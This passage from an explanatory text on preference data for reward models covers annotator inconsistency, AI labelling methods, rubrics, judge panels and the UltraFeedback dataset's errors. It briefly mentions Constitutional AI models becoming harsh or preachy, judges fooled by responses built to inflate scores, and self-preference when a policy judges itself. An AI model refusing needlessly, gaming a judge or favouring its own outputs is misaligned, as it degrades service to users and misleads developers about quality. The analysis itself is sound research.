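Finally, they tested whether inconsistency could change the verdict on a prompt. They divided the PluriHarms annotators into a more consistent and a less consistent half. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers report that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict (harmful or not harmful) on 18.6% of prompts.

### How far the evidence goes

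Many of the inconsistencies counted in the headline rates may be justified. Only 65 of PRISM's 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses. In the other 71, the annotator may have thought one response was better. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, but this figure seems to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs with similar prompts. If the responses in those pairs weren't also similar, the pool would include good and bad answers to the same question, which should receive different scores.

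The PluriHarms rate covers only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. Li and colleagues had generated variants of each original prompt at different levels of harm, and in four of the pairs Ghafouri and colleagues expected one prompt to receive a higher harm rating. A stricter count includes only gaps of more than 30 points on the three equivalent pairs and gaps of more than 15 points in the wrong direction on the other four. By that count, 11.6% of the ratings were inconsistent.

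Some inconsistent ratings are hard to explain away. Two prompts asked, in different words, how to push a nuclear reactor beyond its safety limits, and one person rated them 100 and 0. The first wording averaged 15 points higher than the second, so the wording seems to have shifted people's ratings in the same direction. Two prompts about finding weaknesses in software had almost the same average, yet 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. Wording had no consistent effect there, which fits individual noise at least as well as a framing effect.

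The 44 exact repeats are better evidence of instability, but weak evidence about its cause. Ghafouri and colleagues classified them partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. That criterion largely explains why they classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They also applied the label to a person who rated the same accurate answer about burying a geocache (a container hidden for others to find) 89 one time and 15 the other, but a slip or a lapse of attention would explain the difference just as well. Only four of the 44 cases involved moral or political values, and the researchers classified none of those as non-attitudes. The cases therefore don't support the paper's larger claim that missing preferences are a particular problem for judgements about values.

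The result about majority verdicts has a different weakness, because its measure of inconsistency doesn't use repeated items. It compares how widely a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how widely they vary in general:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within a theme}}{\text{expected variance in a random set of the person's ratings}}$$

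The ratio measures how well a prompt's theme predicts an annotator's ratings, not whether the annotator would give the same ratings again. An annotator who gave mild prompts 20 and severe ones 90, whatever the theme, would get a ratio of about 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Another who gave every prompt about child safety 90 and every prompt about privacy 20 would get a ratio of 0. The first annotator would look less consistent, despite paying more attention to what each prompt asks for.

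The size of the effect is also unclear. The 13.2-point figure is the gap between the two halves of the annotators, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The researchers also drew groups of five annotators to simulate a small project. When they drew only from the more consistent half, the majority verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms (11%). It changed on another 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Together these are 18.7% of the prompts, so the published 18.6% may combine both tests.

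Both datasets contain ratings, while most reward models learn from choices. A person can score two responses 80 and 60 one day and 60 and 40 the next and still prefer the same one. But choices are unstable too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated only 68% of their choices, even though they were judging answers to their own questions and had more reason than most annotators to care.

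In a larger test, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices within and between sessions. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers about 6–20% of the time, depending on the choice, and did so more often when the choice was difficult. This is direct evidence that people reverse choices as well as ratings, although moral dilemmas differ from comparisons of chatbot responses.

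### Inattention, noise and the replies

Inattention could explain many of the inconsistent scores. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency also occurs among annotators who pass attention checks and judge clear items consistently, and that it varies with content and wording. The kidney study supports the first point, since Keswani and colleagues still found inconsistency after excluding anyone who failed an attention check. But passing a check doesn't prove that someone read every item carefully, and even attentive people sometimes make mistakes.

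Another objection is that existing statistical methods can handle these problems. The Bradley-Terry model predicts more reversals when two responses are close in quality, and extended versions can estimate each annotator's reliability or each item's ambiguity. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* takes this approach and estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data are noise. Zhang and colleagues would probably attribute many of the disagreements behind those labels to taste.

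Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer noise models are possible but argue that they blur important distinctions. For example, an answer that carries no information needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording. They also say that the errors lean towards lower harm ratings, which a standard noise model handles badly. The argument about lost distinctions is stronger than the one about the direction of errors, which is weak because it depends on the inconsistency ratio. If half the labels favour A, everyone may be indifferent, or two groups may hold firm, opposite views. A model with only one label from each person can't distinguish these cases. It could with repeated labels, so the two sides have less to disagree about than it seems, but both need repeated labels and most projects don't collect them.

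Ghafouri and colleagues dispute the argument that errors average out in large datasets, because shared errors, such as a reaction to alarming words, do not. A defender of current practice might also say that the resulting models work well, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering or weighting labels by consistency produces a better reward model. Their evidence makes a good case for repeating some items, but it doesn't show what share of preference labels is meaningless.

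### What to do about each cause

The remedy for carelessness is to collect the label again from someone else. Disagreement with the majority is not enough to identify a careless annotator, since a psychiatrist with stricter standards may also disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking whether annotators give the same answer twice, by making 5–8% of each person's items repeats, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to catch someone answering at random but not to rank good annotators, because the margin of error for someone who gives the same answer on 80% of 20 repeats is about 18 percentage points either way.

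If the task is unclear, developers should fix the instructions and relabel a sample. Concrete examples help, as do separate questions about qualities such as accuracy and completeness. Interviews with annotators can reveal differences in interpretation that repeated items miss, because a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look consistent. An ambiguous prompt needs its missing context, or a rule for when the model should ask the user to clarify. If a new rule settles a dispute about values, developers should record it as their own policy and not present the higher agreement as evidence that people's views have converged.

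It is usually best to drop items on which people have no settled preference. For greetings and thanks, developers need only check that the response is acceptable, rather than score it out of 100. For harder items, they can offer an "unsure" option and track how often annotators use it. This differs from a tie, which means the responses are equally good. If a preference changes with the wording, developers can test several wordings and treat the result as weak evidence. Preferences can also change over time. Keswani and colleagues found that some people came to rely on fewer factors in later sessions, while others changed their answers without a clear pattern. Developers have reason to prefer an annotator's later answer if it reflects a considered change of mind rather than random variation.

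When annotators disagree because of real differences in taste or values, that is a reason to keep every answer instead of only the majority answer. The simplest way is to store each label with an anonymous ID for the annotator. Jafari and colleagues also suggest asking experts to state their approach before they begin, so that later users know which approach produced each rating. Li and colleagues found that adapting safety models to individual annotators improved predictions of their harm ratings, though the models still made many errors.

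A soft label records the share of people who prefer each response, but a 50% label can mean either that people are indifferent or that they are sharply divided. Zhang and colleagues addressed this with a reward model that predicts an average score and a spread for each response. It treats a difference of less than 0.5 points as a tie and one of 1.5 or more as a significant preference. For two responses with the same average score and independently varying scores, the model predicts that 92% of people will judge them tied if each has a standard deviation of 0.2. If each has a standard deviation of 1, it predicts that 28% will judge them tied, 14% will significantly prefer one response and 14% will significantly prefer the other.

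On the test where ordinary reward models did slightly worse than chance, this version scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. It predicted individual preferences about as accurately as the ordinary models. A second version, which predicts how many people would give each rating from 1 to 5, reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2 but was slightly less accurate at predicting preferences. Both are useful for finding pairs that need more labels or human review, but would still miss many disputes.

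Developers who keep the spread of labels must still choose what the policy should do with it. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed to respect different views can still reduce several acceptable answers to one target at the end. The policy can follow the user's stated preference when annotators disagree about length or format. For disagreements about safety, developers may need one rule for everyone, but the stored labels will still show how many annotators disagreed with it.

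## Collecting labels from a language model

An AI labeller compares the responses, but people still choose the criteria, the model that applies them, and the checks on its labels.

### From a prompt to a soft label

A simple version of the procedure comes from Google, where Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used PaLM 2, a family of general-purpose language models, to label summaries of Reddit posts and responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They did no special training for labelling. Their prompt has up to four parts:

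1. Instructions, which tell the model that it is an expert rater and must output 1 or 2.
2. Optional examples, each with a post, two summaries and the right choice.
3. The pair to label, with the responses numbered 1 and 2.
4. An ending, "Preferred Summary=", after which the natural next token is a number.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so Lee and colleagues can compute a label from the probabilities of "1" and "2" without needing the model to write either number. They rescale the two probabilities to add up to one. If "1" has a probability of 0.56 and "2" has 0.24, the label for the first response is 0.56/(0.56 + 0.24) = 0.70. The reward model then trains on this soft label.

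In Constitutional AI, which used a similar method, Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from binary ones. They think this is because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, as they were on a set of test questions. A soft label from one model expresses that model's confidence, while one based on many annotators reflects the share of people who would choose the response.

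### Asking in both orders

An AI labeller's choice can depend on which response comes first. Lee and colleagues therefore ran every comparison twice, swapping the responses the second time, and averaged the results. Suppose response A gets 0.70 when shown first and 0.40 when shown second. The label is (0.70 + 0.40)/2 = 0.55. Using only one order would have been misleading, because the order determines whether A wins.

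| Case | A shown first | A shown second | Label for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| A slight but steady preference | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| A choice based almost entirely on position | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| A clear preference for A | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The top two cases get the same label for different reasons, so both answers are worth storing. If the gap between the answers is large, the pair may need a better labeller or a person.

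Swapping doubles the number of model calls and corrects only for position. A longer response is longer in both orders, so averaging the two results does not remove a preference for length. Position affected the smallest PaLM 2 model much more than the larger ones, and the section on biases gives the figures.

### What changes agreement with people

Lee and colleagues tested different prompts on 3,000–4,000 pairs per task. The table shows how often the largest PaLM 2 model agreed with human annotators.

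| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short instructions and two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Short instructions and reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed instructions and two examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed instructions and reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

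To have the model reason before its verdict, the researchers first ask it to explain which response is better. They then add the explanation to the prompt, followed by the usual ending, and read off the probabilities. This raised agreement by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points on all three tasks when the instructions were short, but added little when they were detailed.

The detailed instructions for summaries defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as a guide for annotators would. They raised agreement by 1.3 points on summaries but made little difference on the other tasks, perhaps because "helpful" and "harmless" need less explanation. Examples helped only with harmlessness, and using eight examples cut agreement on summaries to 69.8%. With samples of this size, each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so many of these differences are too small to support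 a general rule.

The size of the labeller mattered far more. On summaries, agreement was 78.0% for the largest model, 73.8% for a smaller one and 62.7% for the smallest. All three are much weaker than current models, so the trend with size is more informative than the exact percentages.

The evidence conflicts on whether averaging over several explanations helps. Bai and colleagues found a small benefit from averaging the verdicts from five sampled explanations. When Lee and colleagues averaged 16, agreement with human labels fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, with the largest drop at the most random sampling setting. Developers need some human labels of their own to test which settings work. Lee and colleagues used theirs to pick the best prompt for each task before labelling the full datasets.

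They also compare the 78.0% with the 73–77% agreement among people on the same kind of summaries. This comparison favours the AI labeller because the 78.0% covers only pairs on which the annotator was highly confident, while the human figures also include closer calls.

An AI judge's agreement with people also depends on which people rate the outputs. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one AI judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowd workers. The correlation was 0.43–0.61 with the experts but only 0.03–0.07 with the crowd workers. The crowd workers' combined ratings were reliable, so carelessness doesn't explain the gap. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd workers' ratings no better than the AI judge's scores did, and using a judge 64 times larger did not close the gap. An agreement rate therefore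 means little unless developers report who the raters were.

### Where the criteria come from

The simplest option is to ask one general question, such as which summary is better. The labeller then applies whatever unwritten standard of quality it learned in its own training.

Constitutional AI made the criteria explicit. For each pair of responses to a harmful prompt, the labelling model received the conversation, the two responses and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. One principle asked for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Bai and colleagues found that varying the principle gave a more robust reward model than using the same one throughout. They produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way and combined them with 135,296 human-labelled helpfulness comparisons.

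When the labelling model reasons before answering, it usually states which response is better, so the probability it then gives that response is close to 1, even if the two were almost equally good. Models trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities to between 0.40 and 0.60. A label of 0.98 pushes the reward model towards a gap of 3.9 between the two scores, while a label of 0.60 pushes it towards a gap of only 0.4. The limit prevents overconfidence, but it also gives almost every pair the same strength of preference.

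Written principles are easy to change. When some of the trained models became too harsh or preachy, Bai and colleagues rewrote principles to discourage accusatory responses, and the models' behaviour seemed to improve. With human labels, the same change would have meant giving annotators new instructions and paying for new comparisons. Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles in an ad hoc way for research, and that a wider group should redevelop them.

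A labeller may not follow principles that conflict with its training. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) tested this by reversing a set of human preferences, so that the worse response counted as the better one. Without principles, GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels. The researchers then had it propose principles to explain 65 of the reversed choices, and kept the principles that best reproduced those choices. With these principles, GPT-4o matched 66% of reversed labels on new pairs. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles. Written criteria can therefore override much, but not all, of a model's default judgement, and only if the model is capable enough.

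### Rubrics

A constitution applies the same principles to every prompt, whereas a rubric can list what a good answer to one particular prompt should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, working from a reference answer. An AI judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

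$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if response $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. The table applies these weights to the four answers about the seasons from earlier: A fully explains the tilt of the Earth's axis, B mentions it in one sentence, C wrongly blames the distance from the Sun, and D describes a television series.

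| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the tilt of the axis as the cause | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Explains why the hemispheres have opposite seasons | 0.7 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Avoids blaming the distance from the Sun | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is easy to follow | 0.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

The rubric puts A and B in the right order, but it scores D well above C, the reverse of the annotator's ranking, because D gets credit for avoiding a mistake it had no occasion to make. Adding a second essential criterion, that the response is about the Earth's seasons, would put C ahead, but only by 0.33 to 0.31. Every verdict in the table is correct, so the problem is the list of criteria. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) notes more generally that rubric methods depend on the quality of their criteria.

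Prompt-specific rubrics seem to work better than asking for a single score. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model with different kinds of AI feedback and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench prompts:

| Feedback during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| A score from 1 to 10, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
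| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

In the rubric runs, the judge was given the whole list of criteria and produced one overall score, which worked slightly better than adding up fixed weights. Using one generic list for every prompt worked worse than using prompt-specific lists. HealthBench favours rubrics because it grades answers with rubrics that doctors wrote, and the same model served as judge in training and testing. On a multiple-choice science test without this weakness, rubrics beat plain scores by at most 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

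Scoring a response on separate criteria can miss how well it works as a whole. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses as its reward the average of up to three scores, each between 0 and 1: a rubric score, an overall score from an AI judge, and the share of exact requirements (such as a word limit) that the response meets, as checked by a program. A response that gets 0.8 on the rubric and 0.7 overall but breaks the only exact requirement has a reward of (0.8 + 0.7 + 0)/3 = 0.50. If it met the requirement, the reward would be 0.83.

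With this method, one Qwen judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 66.3% to 78.1%. The largest gain, from 34.4% to 53.8%, was on following precise instructions, where programs help most. But GPT-5, a stronger model, wrote the rubrics, so the Qwen judge may have benefited from GPT-5's knowledge as well as from the format.

### Comparisons or single scores

An AI labeller can compare two responses or score each one separately. Scoring takes fewer calls when there are many responses. Scoring 16 responses takes 16 calls, while comparing all 120 pairs takes 240 if each pair is shown in both orders. Sorting algorithms could skip many of these comparisons, but they are unreliable here because AI verdicts are sometimes circular (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A). *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites evidence that comparisons agree better with human judgments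 than scores do, but give more weight to superficial traits such as length and tone. Single scores are easier to inflate with responses designed to fool the judge.

Single scores also produce many ties. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had GPT-5 score responses from 0 to 100 and found that it used only about 20 different values. In a sample of 7,000 pairs, 3,662 had tied scores even though a reference verdict favoured one response. When GPT-5 directly compared the responses in these tied pairs, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was right 78.5% of the time.

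That test covered only pairs with a known winner. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) covers the case where neither response is better. Two small OpenAI models gave both sets of responses nearly the same average score, with gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. The models still picked winners when asked to compare responses, but on many questions with almost no gap in scores, the winner changed when the researchers repeated the comparison. Soft labels, repeated comparisons and a tie option help separate real differences from arbitrary choices.

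### One labeller or a panel

Several labellers can vote on each pair. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of small models from different families matched human ratings better than one large model did. In another study it cites, two small judges reliably repeated their own scores, but those scores correlated only weakly with human ratings. Asking the same model again therefore checks its consistency but doesn't add an independent judgment.

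A panel helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. If $n$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging them reduces random error as much as this number of independent judges would:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. *JuryProbe* (2026) warns that judges may all accept the same false claim, and checks risky cases against evidence. *Who can we trust?* (2026) instead estimates how reliable each judge is and weights its comparisons accordingly. Even with these methods, a panel's agreement does not prove that a label is right.

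### Labelling a dataset or scoring during training

In the standard method, the AI labeller works through a fixed set of pairs once, and its labels train a reward model. Lee and colleagues also tried removing the reward model. In their direct method, a language model rates each new response from 1 to 10 while the policy trains. They take the probability $P(i)$ of each score and calculate the average:

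$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i)$$

If the model gives probabilities of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the weighted average is 7.1. Using this average produces fewer ties than taking the most likely whole number. The researchers then rescale it to between −1 and 1 and use it as the reward.

Direct scoring avoids the problem of a reward model trained only on the policy's early responses, and in their experiments it matched or beat the standard method. But it needs a model call for every response. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt, so one pass through 20,000 prompts requires 320,000 scores. If a rubric has ten items and each needs its own call, the total rises to 3.2 million calls. Developers label a stored dataset only once, so they can use a larger labeller, and they can inspect the labels before training on them.

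*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of calls by checking only selected criteria. It uses a statistical model from educational testing that estimates a student's ability from which questions the student got right and how informative each question is. The response takes the place of the student, and the criteria replace the questions.

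Direct scoring also makes the judge's errors harder to contain. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that training can amplify even small scoring errors if they are consistent.

### What the labels cost

Lee and colleagues estimated the cost of labelling a pair of summaries at GPT-4's prices in September 2023, which were 3 cents per 1,000 tokens read and 6 cents per 1,000 written. Each comparison used 830 tokens of prompt and 61 of explanation, and ran in both orders:

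$$2 \times \frac{830 \times \$0.03 + 61 \times \$0.06}{1{,}000} \approx \$0.06$$

The estimate for human labels uses the list price of Google's labelling service, about 11 cents per 50 words. A post and two summaries averaged 304 words, so a human label would cost $0.67, about 11 times as much as an AI label. Labelling 100,000 pairs would cost about $6,000 with AI and $67,000 with humans. These figures leave out the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the AI labeller.

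More recently, *Autorubric* (2026) reported spending about $12 on AI judging for a short training run that went through about 320 prompts five times, with an average of seven criteria per prompt. Judging all the responses sampled for a prompt therefore cost less than one cent per pass. The task is different from the earlier one, so the two figures don't show exactly how much the price fell. The $12 excludes the work of the experts who prepared the criteria, which can easily cost more than the judging.

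### What laboratories disclosed in 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude (*Claude's Constitution*; Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) and said that Claude uses it to generate several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. The earlier version listed separate principles, while the new one explains the reasons behind them so that the model can apply them to cases nobody anticipated. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of rankings or their share of the preference data.

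DeepSeek went further in replacing human labels. For tasks that are hard to check automatically, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing conventional reward models with rubrics and a generative reward model, which is a language model that reasons about a response before scoring it. The policy itself serves as the generative reward model, and DeepSeek trains it to judge and to answer at the same time. The company reports needing only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations", without saying how many. Using one model for both jobs creates a risk of self-preference, which the section on biases covers.

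NVIDIA still calls this stage RLHF, although a language model supplies the reward. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports using a large generative reward model to improve chat, and in June 2026 NVIDIA released the reward model it had used for Nemotron 3 Ultra. A model card hosted by FriendliAI, *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026), describes the version for Nemotron 3 Super. This model reads a conversation and two candidate responses, then gives each response a helpfulness score and the pair a ranking score. Outsiders can run the released judges on their own pairs and measure their errors, which they cannot do with the judges used to train Claude.

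## UltraFeedback: how a large AI-labelled dataset was built

UltraFeedback is a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses that GPT-4 scored. It came out in October 2023, when most open preference datasets were small or covered a single task. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built it to show that AI labels could provide varied preference data on a scale that open-source developers couldn't afford with human annotators.

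### Prompts and responses

The 63,967 prompts come from six public datasets:

| Source | What it contains | Prompts taken |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Conversations that users had with ChatGPT | 20,000 |
| Evol-Instruct | Instructions that a language model made more complex | 10,000 |
| UltraChat | Conversations that GPT-3.5 generated | 10,000 |
| FLAN | Standard language tasks in many formats | 3,000 with worked reasoning, and 10 from each other task |
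| TruthfulQA | Questions that people often answer with a common falsehood | All |
| FalseQA | Questions with a false premise | The whole training set |

For each prompt, Cui and colleagues picked four models at random from a pool of 17. The pool ranged from GPT-4 and Google's Bard to much weaker models such as Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. It also included different sizes of the same model, such as Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. If only strong models had written in a certain style, a reward model could have learned to recognise the style instead of the quality.

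To vary the responses further, the team gave each model a randomly chosen principle to follow, such as being truthful or helpful. Under one principle, the model had to end its response with a percentage showing its confidence.

### Two sets of scores

GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

- Instruction-following: whether the response does what the prompt asks and respects limits such as a required format.
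- Truthfulness: whether it fits the facts and the prompt, and doesn't contradict itself.
- Honesty: whether it admits what it doesn't know and expresses the right amount of uncertainty.
- Helpfulness: whether it gives useful and correct information.

GPT-4 rated each quality in a separate request, which described what each score meant. It saw all four responses together, so that it would hold them to the same standard, and gave a reason for each score. The dataset has 255,864 responses with four of these scores each, or just over a million in total.

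In a separate request, GPT-4 received one response at a time, wrote a critique of it and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. A response's quality can therefore be measured by the average of its four scores or by its overall score, and the two often disagree.

### One prompt, several possible pairs

One of the ShareGPT prompts asks for the best time to take vitamin D supplements. The table shows the real instruction-following scores for its four responses. The other scores are invented to show how the choice of rule affects the pairs.

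| Response from | Instruction-following (real) | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average | Overall, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.50 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.50 | 8 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 | 7 |
| UltraLM-13B | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6 |

GPT-4 marked down Falcon's response and its own for lack of detail. From these scores, developers could make any of the following pairs:

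| Rule | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average against a random other | Llama 2 | Falcon, GPT-4 or UltraLM |
| Highest overall score against a random other | GPT-4 | Falcon, Llama 2 or UltraLM |
| Highest average against the lowest | Llama 2 | Falcon |
| Highest average against every other | Llama 2 | Falcon, GPT-4 and UltraLM, in three pairs |
| Every possible pair, by average | The higher of the two | The lower of the two, in six pairs |

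The first two rules can select the same two responses but give them opposite preference labels. The gap between the selected responses' average scores could be 0.25, 0.75 or 1.25 under the first rule, but is always 1.25 under the third.

Cui and colleagues used every pair, ordered by average score, to train their reward model, UltraRM. This gave 340,025 pairs, about 89% of the possible number, and ties probably account for the rest. Like Llama 2's developers, they also required a larger gap in scores for stronger preferences:

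$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}) - m\big)$$

The margin $m$ is the difference between GPT-4's scores for the two responses, rescaled to at most 1. If the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one, a margin of 0.5 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.47, so training keeps widening the gap.

### Testing the labels against human choices

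Cui and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter UltraRM on four datasets of human preferences: Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, answers from OpenAI's web-browsing model WebGPT, summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' project, and votes on online forums (Stanford SHP). The table shows how often each version predicted the human choice.

| Training data | Anthropic | WebGPT | Summaries | Stanford SHP | Average |
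|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback alone, average scores | 66.7% | 65.1% | 66.8% | 68.4% | 66.8% |
| The same, plus human-labelled datasets | 71.0% | 65.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 71.0% |
| UltraFeedback's overall scores, plus human-labelled datasets | 71.0% | 62.0% | 73.0% | 73.6% | 69.9% |

The best earlier open reward model with results on all four tests averaged 60.1%. A score of 66.8% is also respectable given how often annotators disagree.

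The rise to 71.0% is limited evidence about the value of human labels, because the added training data came from the Anthropic, summarisation and Stanford datasets, which also supplied three of the four tests. On WebGPT, which none of the three versions had trained on, adding human labels raised accuracy by only 0.1 points. Most of the gain may therefore come from learning patterns specific to those three datasets.

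The overall scores also did worst on WebGPT. Cui and colleagues suggest that separate qualities are easier to judge precisely, and that scoring responses together keeps the standard consistent. Errors in the overall scores, described below, may also have contributed if the team had not yet corrected them.

The team also compared GPT-4 with three students on 400 pairs, 100 of them from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7% of the time, while the students agreed with one another 55–58%. These rates look low partly because ties counted as a third option. GPT-4 matched the students' majority verdict on 68.6% of pairs.

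Finally, they used UltraRM to train a chat model, UltraLM-13B, with PPO. Its average win rate on three benchmarks, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 52.9% to 69.7%. On a smaller sample that the students also judged, GPT-4 gave the trained model a win rate of 67.3% and the students gave it 64.3%. These averages are close partly because differences on separate prompt sets cancelled out. On prompts from UltraChat, the students preferred the trained model 46% of the time and GPT-4 preferred it 61%, while on Evol-Instruct the students rated it more favourably than GPT-4 did.

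### Zephyr and later open models

UltraFeedback became well known through Zephyr, a chat model from Hugging Face. To build Zephyr, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 UltraChat conversations, then trained it on UltraFeedback with DPO. They used no human labels, and their training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 processors. When they skipped the fine-tuning on UltraChat, DPO failed almost completely.

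They paired the top-scoring response with a random other instead of the worst one, because they wanted more varied and more difficult pairs.

On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10. Llama 2 Chat 70B, which is ten times larger and was trained on human feedback, scored 6.86. Llama 2 did slightly better on AlpacaEval, with a win rate of 92.7% compared with Zephyr's 90.6%. GPT-4 labelled the training data and judged both tests, so the scores may reward a model for matching GPT-4's preferences. Zephyr was much weaker than the leading commercial models at mathematics and coding, and Tunstall and colleagues did not address safety.

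*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes this kind of training as distillation from more capable models rather than learning from human feedback. The policy learns from both stronger models' responses and GPT-4's judgments of them.

Developers of later open models, including Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, also sampled responses from many models and had an AI judge score them. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) found that Tulu 3's preference data overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback.

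### Errors and cleaned versions

Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, found a serious fault in the overall scores while preparing to train its own model, Notus. According to the model's documentation, Argilla's staff sorted the chosen responses by score and noticed that some of the highest-rated ones were poor. GPT-4's critiques of these responses were highly negative, but the recorded score was usually 10. Argilla narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples and reported it to the dataset's developers.

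The error was especially damaging for DPO. If Falcon's vitamin D response had wrongly received a 10, it would have become the chosen response, and whichever of the other three the rule picked as the rejected response would have been better.

The fault also affected Zephyr's training data. Tunstall and colleagues say they selected the response with the highest mean score, but Sun and colleagues say the released pairs use the highest overall score. Argilla reports the same mismatch in Zephyr's pairs, which supports the second description.

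Argilla switched to the average of the four scores, which changed the chosen response for about half of the prompts. The 2,000 faulty examples are only about 3% of the prompts, so they can't explain most of these changes. Ties and ordinary differences between GPT-4's two ways of scoring probably explain the rest.

Notus used Zephyr's recipe with the new pairs and beat Zephyr on AlpacaEval. This suggests that the new pairs were better, but doesn't show whether removing the errors or averaging the scores caused the improvement. Argilla left open which kind of score would work better once the errors were fixed.

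UltraFeedback's prompts include the questions from TruthfulQA, which developers also use to test models. Cui and colleagues had searched for overlaps with three test sets and removed 48 prompts, but they did not check other tests thoroughly and advised users to do so. Zephyr was trained on UltraFeedback, so its TruthfulQA score of 57.4%, the highest among the 7-billion-parameter models in its comparison, is not a clean measure of truthfulness.

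Hugging Face's *preference datasets for dpo* lists three corrected versions of UltraFeedback from Argilla. The first uses average scores, the second also removes the TruthfulQA prompts, and the third keeps all the rejected responses instead of picking one at random.

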